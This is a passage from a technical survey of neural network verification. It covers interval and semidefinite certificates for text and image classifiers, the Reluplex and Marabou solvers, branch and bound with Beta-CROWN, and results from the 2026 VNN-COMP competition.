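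*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), by Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, all at Stanford, applies these methods to text. Words don't vary continuously, so the verifier works with the vectors that represent them inside a network. An attacker may replace each word of a movie review with any of up to eight similar words, provided that the result is still plausible English. The median review has 10³¹ variants. For each word, the verifier takes the smallest box that contains the word's vector and those of its substitutes, then propagates intervals through the network.

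The Stanford group also derived interval rules for the multiplications and softmax functions in recurrent and attention networks. For example, the extreme values of a product always occur where each factor is at one of its limits. A convolutional network trained on the interval bounds was provably correct on every variant for 74.2% of reviews. An attack reduced its accuracy to 75.0%, compared with 7.9% for a normally trained network. Training on the bounds lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

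Training also had to adapt the word vectors. The network passes each vector through a learned layer before computing the box, and this layer can move similar words closer together to make the box tighter. Without this step, certified accuracy never exceeded 52.2%, barely better than guessing whether a review is positive or negative.

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) considers an attacker who may change only a few symbols in a sentence. The method encloses the permitted sentences in a simplex, the smallest convex set around a list of points, because a box around the whole sentence would let every symbol change at once. For up to δ substitutions, the points are the original sentence and, for each possible single substitution, the point δ times as far from the original in the same direction.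 Making δ substitutions in different places gives the average of δ of these points, so every permitted sentence lies inside the simplex. After the first layer, the method uses ordinary intervals.

The main test allowed three typing errors in a sentence from a movie review, each replacing a letter with a neighbor on the keyboard. Some sentences had 1.4 million variants, still few enough to check one by one. An adversarially trained network was 74.9% accurate under a standard attack but was correct on every variant of only 25.8% of sentences. One missed error, which changed "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times", made the network classify a negative review as positive. The network trained on the interval bounds was correct on every variant of 73.1% of sentences. With synonyms, which allow far fewer variants, it did only slightly better than the adversarially trained network,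 at 76.5% compared with 74.6%.

Both groups used shallow networks. Huang and colleagues expected the intervals to be looser in deeper networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they were too loose to use on BERT, a language model with over 100 million parameters. A different method in that paper certified 76.45% of movie reviews. All these results are for text classification, and Jia and colleagues left open whether intervals could give useful bounds for translation and other tasks in which a model writes text.

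### Learning the set of changes

For changes that are hard to define, such as lighting, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn the set of allowed inputs from pairs of original and altered images. They train a generator g that takes an image x and a short list of numbers z and produces an altered image. The learned set is

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

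An attacker can then search over z, much as an ordinary attack searches over pixel changes.

Wong and Kolter propose that such a set should contain a close approximation of each real altered image, and that a random choice of z should make real alterations reasonably likely. They prove that their generator, a conditional variational autoencoder, has both properties if training reduces its loss far enough. On photographs of scenes under 25 kinds of lighting, the closest image in the learned set differed from the real one by an average squared error of 0.006.

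Wong and Kolter used the set to train a network that labels the materials in a photograph. At the largest radius, its accuracy under attack was 35.4%, compared with 27.1% for a network trained directly on the differently lit photographs. These figures are not guarantees, but Wong and Kolter also produced certificates, using randomized smoothing over z instead of a convex relaxation.

A relaxation would also have to cover the generator, so Dathathri and colleagues tested whether their semidefinite solver, SDP-FO, could handle one. They used a variational autoencoder trained on MNIST, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and uses a decoder to reconstruct the image from that list. The specification requires the squared reconstruction error to stay below 40.97 under small changes to the list. This threshold is the median squared distance from an image of a digit to the nearest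 image of a different digit.

The error is quadratic in the decoder's outputs, so it fits the semidefinite relaxation directly. Interval arithmetic instead adds up the separate worst cases for all the pixels. With a decoder of about 10,000 units, SDP-FO verified half of the 100 test images at a radius of about 0.5 standard deviations of the compressed values. Interval arithmetic verified half only when the radius was cut to about 0.01. Up to a radius of 0.1, SDP-FO's results also closely matched those of an attack.

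### Random weights and random noise

All the specifications above concern networks that always give the same output for the same input. Some networks draw their weights at random each time and average the results, which gives a measure of uncertainty. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) extended DeepMind's dual bound to such networks and to random inputs. Its specification requires a given function of the output distribution to be at most zero for every input distribution in a set. For example, the average confidence in any label must stay below a limit for an unfamiliar kind of image.

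The original dual multiplies the error in each of the network's equations by a number. Berrada and colleagues replace this linear penalty with an arbitrary function of a layer's values, called a functional multiplier. A simplified form of their own example shows why this helps. Let X be a random number between 0 and 1, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 that is cut off outside that range. The task is to bound the average of e⁻ˣ from above. For any function λ,

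average of e⁻ˣ ≤ max (e⁻ˣ − λ(x)) + average of λ(X),

where the maximum runs over all x from 0 to 1.

With λ = 0, this is the worst case over X, and the bound is 1. The best linear function, λ(x) = −0.63x, uses the average of X and gives 0.66. Setting λ(x) = e⁻ˣ gives the exact answer, 0.61. (Berrada and colleagues give a bound of 0.37, which is below the true value. They take the average of X to be 1, but cutting off the distribution lowers it to 0.54.)

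In a network, each layer has its own function λ. When the specification concerns an average, some choice of these functions gives the exact answer, but finding it is as hard as solving the original problem. Simple functions give a looser bound that is much easier to compute. With linear functions, the method reduces to the 2018 dual on ordinary networks, and with quadratic functions it can reproduce Stanford's semidefinite relaxation.

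On a digit classifier with random weights, linear multipliers raised the certified accuracy from 60.2% to 74.6%. Other experiments measured the chance that a network is more confident about a familiar image than an unfamiliar one, which would be 50% for guessing. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with an attacker able to change the unfamiliar images by up to 0.001 per pixel, the guaranteed score rose from 0% to 29.5%. The score under an actual attack was 67.4%. Because the guaranteed score is below 50%, it doesn't prove that the network does better than guessing.

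A third test replaced the attacker with independent random noise of up to 0.04 per pixel. The guaranteed score was 5.4% using only the limits on the noise and 5.6% with linear multipliers. Making the multipliers nonlinear by adding an exponential term raised it to 23.2%, because the exponential accounts for how unlikely it is that independent noise in many pixels will all push in the same harmful direction.

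### Treating the specification as part of the network

A newer approach from Shi, Jin and colleagues, including Kolter, avoids deriving a separate relaxation for each specification. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) attaches the specification to the network's outputs as additional operations. The verifier then computes linear bounds for the combined calculation, including any multiplication, division or sine in it. If these bounds are too loose, it splits the range of one value and bounds each part separately.

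This lets a single program verify recurrent networks, vision transformers and a power-grid problem in which a neural network helps decide how to run the generators. The specification for the grid problem includes the nonlinear equations of alternating current. The splitting matters most for strongly curved functions. On a network with four layers of 100 sine units, it raised the share of verified cases from 4% to 60%. But most of the tests still concern small ℓ∞ perturbations, and a 400-unit network is tiny compared with a language model.

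### What if the specification is wrong?

A network can provably satisfy a specification and still be useless as a model. For example, a network that always predicts a pendulum hanging motionless would never predict a gain in energy, so it would always satisfy the specification. Model A's higher score is informative only because the model also predicts the motion fairly well.

The set of inputs is often harder to choose than the condition on the outputs. Qin and colleagues would like to verify a digit classifier on every reasonable input. They acknowledge that nobody can say exactly what that includes, so they use small balls around test images instead. Huang and colleagues list attacks that their specification doesn't cover, such as paraphrasing a sentence. Jia and colleagues call robustness to word substitutions "necessary (but not sufficient)" for understanding language.

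A larger set does not always make a better specification. Jia and colleagues considered treating all similar words as identical, which would make the network robust automatically. But this also merges dissimilar words that are connected by a chain of similar ones, and it put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A network that was robust at every possible input would have to treat all of these alike. A useful specification therefore has to require robustness around real examples but not at every possible input.

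One reply to the objection is that testing with an attack also requires a set of allowed changes. Wong and Kolter note that established guidelines for testing robustness require researchers to state one. A proof at least holds for every change in that set. This mattered for the typing errors, where the attack made a network's robust accuracy of 25.8% look almost three times as high.

The set can also be learned from data, which allows it to include changes that nobody can describe with a formula. But the guarantee then depends on the generator. A small average error on test photographs doesn't ensure that the set contains every real change of lighting, and the generator may also produce images that no real lighting could. Berrada and colleagues similarly warn that if the assumed noise distribution is wrong, people may overestimate how reliable a system is, with possibly catastrophic results.

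The objection is weaker where engineers can state the requirement directly, as with the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified. In other cases too, a short formula is much easier to inspect than a network's weights, and a reader can work out that the semantic specification allows a network to label an airplane as a cat. A learned specification lacks this advantage because it is itself a neural network.

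## Exact solvers: Reluplex at Stanford and the later use of fast bounds inside complete verifiers

Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, an exact solver, in February 2017, eight months before the university's first semidefinite certificate. They tested Reluplex on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. It is a complete verifier and works on a network as it is. Exact solvers and fast bounds began as separate lines of research, but the best complete verifiers now use bounds closely related to Wong and Kolter's.

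### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex checks a property of a network by searching for a counterexample, which is a set of values that satisfies the network's equations, the limits on the inputs and the negation of the property. If the solver shows that no such values exist, it has proved the property.

Without the ReLUs, this would be a system of linear equations and inequalities, which the simplex method solves. Simplex keeps the equations true at every step but temporarily lets some variables lie outside their limits. It moves one of these variables back inside, adjusts the variables that depend on it, and repeats. It stops when every variable is within its limits, or when one cannot move back, which proves there is no solution.

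Reluplex also allows ReLU constraints to be violated temporarily. It represents each unit by two variables, the input a and the output z, and z can differ from max(0, a) during the search. To repair a violated pair, the solver changes one variable to match the other, and simplex then corrects any bound violations this causes. If the pair is violated again after five repairs, the solver splits the problem into two cases, a ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0, so that the unit is linear in each.

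In the paper's example, a network with one input x computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the question is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. All variables start at 0. The solver raises the output to 0.5 and then the first unit's z to match. That unit's a is still 0, so the solver raises it to 0.5 as well, and the equations then require x = 0.5. Everything now fits, and the solver has found its answer without a split. (The paper describes this network's output as always equal to its input, but its equations give |x|.)

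Reluplex also derives new limits from old ones, which can fix a unit's phase without a split. In the small network from earlier sections, where the margin is 2.5 − z₁ − z₂, a violation requires z₁ + z₂ ≥ 2.5. Neither unit can exceed 2, so each must be at least 0.5 and therefore active. But then z₁ + z₂ = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. This contradiction proves the network robust without any splits. Interval arithmetic and the triangle relaxation both failed on this network because they work from the inputs alone and don't derive consequences from an assumed violation.

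Katz and colleagues found that, on real networks, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for the derived limits to settle all the others. When a contradiction appears, the solver also identifies the split that caused it and undoes every later split at once, a technique from general-purpose logic solvers.

Their program uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error is too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

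### The collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, and were exploring replacing it with 45 neural networks that total less than 3 MB. There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs score the possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

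Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The hours in the table leave out the runs that timed out.

| Property | Networks | Proved | Disproved | Timed out | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
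| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 5, 6, 9, 10. The expected advisory in a given region | 1 each | 4 | 0 | 0 | 89 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |

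The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of the fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but the researchers judged the behavior acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, so the property was wrong.

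The search for property 8 took 116,697 splits, nested at most 69 deep. That is far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of phases for 300 ReLUs.

Katz and colleagues also tested robustness around five arbitrary inputs to one network. The time needed to prove robustness rose steeply with the radius. For one input, it was 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and four hours at 0.1.

The Reluplex researchers also gave eight simpler queries to existing solvers, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Two general logic solvers answered none and two others answered two each. The commercial optimizer Gurobi answered three, and timed out whenever it had to split cases. But the comparison put Gurobi at a disadvantage, because the researchers had described each ReLU with a very large constant M instead of the unit's real limits. When Gurobi relaxes that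 description, the unit's output has practically no upper limit. The quality of the relaxation already mattered a great deal inside exact solvers. Tjeng and colleagues' later exact solver also used mixed-integer optimization, but with tight limits, and it could handle Wong and Kolter's much larger network.

### Stanford's two lines of work

Katz's group wanted to know whether a given network has a given property, while Raghunathan's group wanted to know how low an error it could guarantee and whether training could lower it further. An unproved case matters much more for the first question. If a solver cannot settle property 3, the developers have no assurance about head-on encounters. If a relaxation cannot certify one of 10,000 test images, the certified error rises by 0.01 percentage points. This difference probably explains much of why Katz's group insisted on completeness and Raghunathan's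 group gave it up.

The two groups used tools from different fields. Reluplex combines the simplex method with case splits and conflict analysis from automated reasoning. Katz and colleagues presented it at a conference on computer-aided verification. Raghunathan and colleagues used semidefinite programming, duality and gradient descent, and presented their work at a machine-learning conference.

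The networks differed much less in size than in their inputs or the number of questions asked about them. The Reluplex networks each had 300 ReLUs and took five numbers describing an encounter between aircraft, while the network for the Stanford certificate had 500 ReLUs and took the 784 pixels of a digit image. Katz and colleagues ran 171 queries on the ten properties, and some took more than a day. After training, the Stanford certificate covers the whole MNIST test set with little more computation than it takes to calculate each image's class scores.

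Developers can run a counterexample from Reluplex through the network and study it, but if Reluplex times out, they get no result. The semidefinite certificate always gives a valid bound, but when the bound fails to certify an image, it cannot show whether an attack exists. The bound can also be part of the training loss, whereas Reluplex produces counterexamples one at a time.

In 2017 Katz, Barrett and Dill worked with Nicholas Carlini to use Reluplex to find the smallest change to a given input that makes a network misclassify it. The 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* calls this the ground-truth attack and explains the procedure. Reluplex searches a ball around the input for an adversarial example. If it finds one, the researchers shrink the ball and search again, until the solver proves that none is left. The last example found is the closest one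 to the input, up to the precision of the search.

The exact distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example can be used to evaluate both attacks and certificates, because it is the smallest change with which an attack can succeed and the largest radius a sound certificate can guarantee. It also helps in testing defenses. If an attack needs larger changes after adversarial training, the network may be more robust, or the attack may work less well on it, and exact distances can distinguish the two. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, showed that adversarial training had increased the necessary changes by a factor of 4.2. This was good evidence for a defense that came with no certificate, but the solver was too slow for anything except small networks and a few inputs.

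### From Reluplex to Marabou

Katz and a larger group published Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, in 2019. Like Reluplex, it repairs first and splits later, but it also handles other piecewise-linear activation functions and can divide a query among several processors.

Marabou was not among the 13 tools in the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. The competition still used one of the Marabou team's benchmarks, which joins a digit classifier to a generator that shears the digits, and six tools settled all 72 of its cases. Researchers still build on the original Reluplex algorithm, as in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for convolutional networks.

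Another tool, NeuralSAT from George Mason University, came fourth in the 2026 competition and stays closer to the automated-reasoning tradition than other entrants. It splits cases and learns from conflicts much as a logic solver does, but checks each case by approximating the network's possible values.

### Branch and bound with fast bounds

Branch and bound is a simpler way to organize an exact search. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. If not, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU, splits the problem into two cases, one where it is active and one where it is inactive, and bounds the margin in each. It drops every case with a positive bound and splits the others again. Once it has split every unstable unit in a case, the network is linear there and the bound can be exact, so the search must end.

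For the small network, the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin, so the verifier has to split. Suppose it splits the first unit. If that unit is inactive, only z₂ remains, which is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5 and this case is finished. If the unit is active, the bound is still −0.5, because at (1, 1) the true z₁ is 2 and the relaxation allows z₂ to reach 1. Splitting the second unit divides this active case into two, each with a margin of at least 0.5, so the search proves robustness with three final cases.

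Any sound method can supply the bounds. Early verifiers solved a linear program for each case, which is slow and hard to run on graphics processors. CROWN-style bounds are much faster, but they have two weaknesses when used inside a complete verifier. Wang and colleagues, including Kolter, developed Beta-CROWN in 2021 to remove both.

One weakness is the choice of slopes for the lines that bound unstable ReLUs from below. These slopes are the free α's that Wong and Kolter fixed. An earlier version, α-CROWN, improves them by gradient ascent, and the bound is valid wherever the search stops. For the lower bound on z₁ + z₂ in the small network, it moves α from 0.5 toward 0, where the bound is exact. Fixed slopes suited training because the weights could adapt to them, but a verifier can't change the weights, so it makes sense to use the computation to improve the slopes instead.

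The other weakness is that plain CROWN cannot make full use of the assumption that defines a case. Suppose that in the case where the first unit is inactive, the lower bound on the margin comes down to

1 − (x₁ + x₂),

with both inputs between −1 and 1. Over the whole box, the minimum is −1. But the unit is inactive only if x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, and under that condition the minimum is 1. Beta-CROWN brings the condition in with a multiplier β ≥ 0, and minimizes

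1 − (x₁ + x₂) + β(x₁ + x₂)

over the box. The added term is never positive where the condition holds, so the result is a valid lower bound for every β. It equals 1 − 2|1 − β|, which rises from −1 at β = 0 to the exact value at β = 1. This is weak duality again, with one multiplier for each split unit. The multipliers also help when the assumptions behind a case contradict each other. They can then push the bound above zero, and the verifier drops the case instead of splitting it further.

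With the best α's and β's and the same limits on the hidden units, this bound equals the optimum of the linear program for that case. Beta-CROWN can also optimize the limits, so its bound is often tighter than that of a linear program with fixed limits. It handles many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. Wang and colleagues report that it was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programs. The verifier built on it, α,β-CROWN, won VNN-COMP in 2021.

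### The 2026 competition

The VNN-COMP organizers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each case. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a main track of 24 benchmarks with 3,373 cases in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. The organizers then scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

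α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points and settled 94% of the cases. Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, came second with 2,279, and the French tool PyRAT third with 1,814. The leading tools combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. According to Ladner and colleagues, the same was true in 2025, the edition that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) cover in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code. It gave no wrong answers in the main track.

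One entrant, SuperSimple, runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without an answer if all three are inconclusive. The table compares it with α,β-CROWN on six benchmarks to show how much the splitting adds.

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs | Cases | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Disproved by α,β-CROWN | Not settled | Proved by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 54 |
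| Malware classifiers | 0.1–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0 | 120 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 0 |
| VGG16, for ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over the whole main track, SuperSimple proved 544 cases and α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. These totals make fast bounds without splitting look weaker than they are, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and the designers of the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks had deliberately removed cases that CROWN alone could prove. On the malware classifiers, splitting added only one proof.

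The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN resolved all 18 cases for a network with 138 million weights, although some of these cases allow changes to only one pixel. It did not resolve 77 cases for transformers a thousand times smaller.

Three tools settled every ACAS Xu case within the 116-second limit. The results appear to be in the order of the original properties, since the counterexamples to properties 3 and 4 fall on exactly the three networks that Katz and colleagues left out. If so, PyRAT proved property 1 for all 45 networks in less than three seconds each, including the four on which Reluplex timed out. Property 6, which took Reluplex 50 hours, took Vibecheck 8 seconds. α,β-CROWN took 0.4 seconds to find a counterexample to property 7, which Reluplex could not settle. Faster hardware and years of tuning on this benchmark account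 for some of the gain. It also helps that the networks have only five inputs, because a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the ReLUs. Cutting each range into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes, whereas doing the same to 784 pixels would give 10⁷⁸⁴.

Reluplex had reported 35 counterexamples and one proof for property 2 across 36 networks. On the same networks, the competition's tools found 34 counterexamples and two proofs, and five tools agreed on both proofs. One of Reluplex's counterexamples was therefore probably false, perhaps because of the rounding errors that Katz and colleagues had warned about.

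Some of the proofs accepted in the competition deserve similar caution. The organizers check counterexamples by running the network, but they accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, which samples inputs and is unsound by its developer's account, got credit for 204 proofs. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. That benchmark excludes images for which its designers could find adversarial examples, so a false proof would be hard to expose. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues list independently checkable proofs as a long-term goal.

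### Complete verifiers with a time limit

A complete verifier that runs out of time, like an incomplete one, returns a valid bound that may be too loose to prove anything. An incomplete method becomes complete when branch and bound calls it often enough. "Complete" and "incomplete" therefore now describe how long a program may run more than what kind of program it is. Chiu and colleagues note that branch and bound usually becomes less effective as the radius grows, because more units are unstable and the bound for each case is looser.

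Training still makes a large difference, as a benchmark Kaulen contributed in 2026 shows. He trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP, which mixes an attack with interval bounds, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results in percent.

| Network | ε | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
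| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |

At 2/255, the standard network beats both AD-CERT and CC-Dist in clean and certified accuracy. The wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but the verifier left so many images undecided that either could be more robust. The true robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide network and between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard one. At 8/255, where training has to rely much more on the interval bounds, few images remain undecided. Across all six networks, the verifier ran for about 35 days of computing time on images it never settled. Kaulen regards this as a major obstacle to progress in certified training, because a better network is of limited use if nobody can prove that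 it is better.

Exact search has rarely been used in training. An exception in the 2026 competition is a small drone controller with only six inputs, whose designers combined certified training with branch and bound to prove that the drone's flight is stable. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 of its cases, and no other tool settled more than nine.
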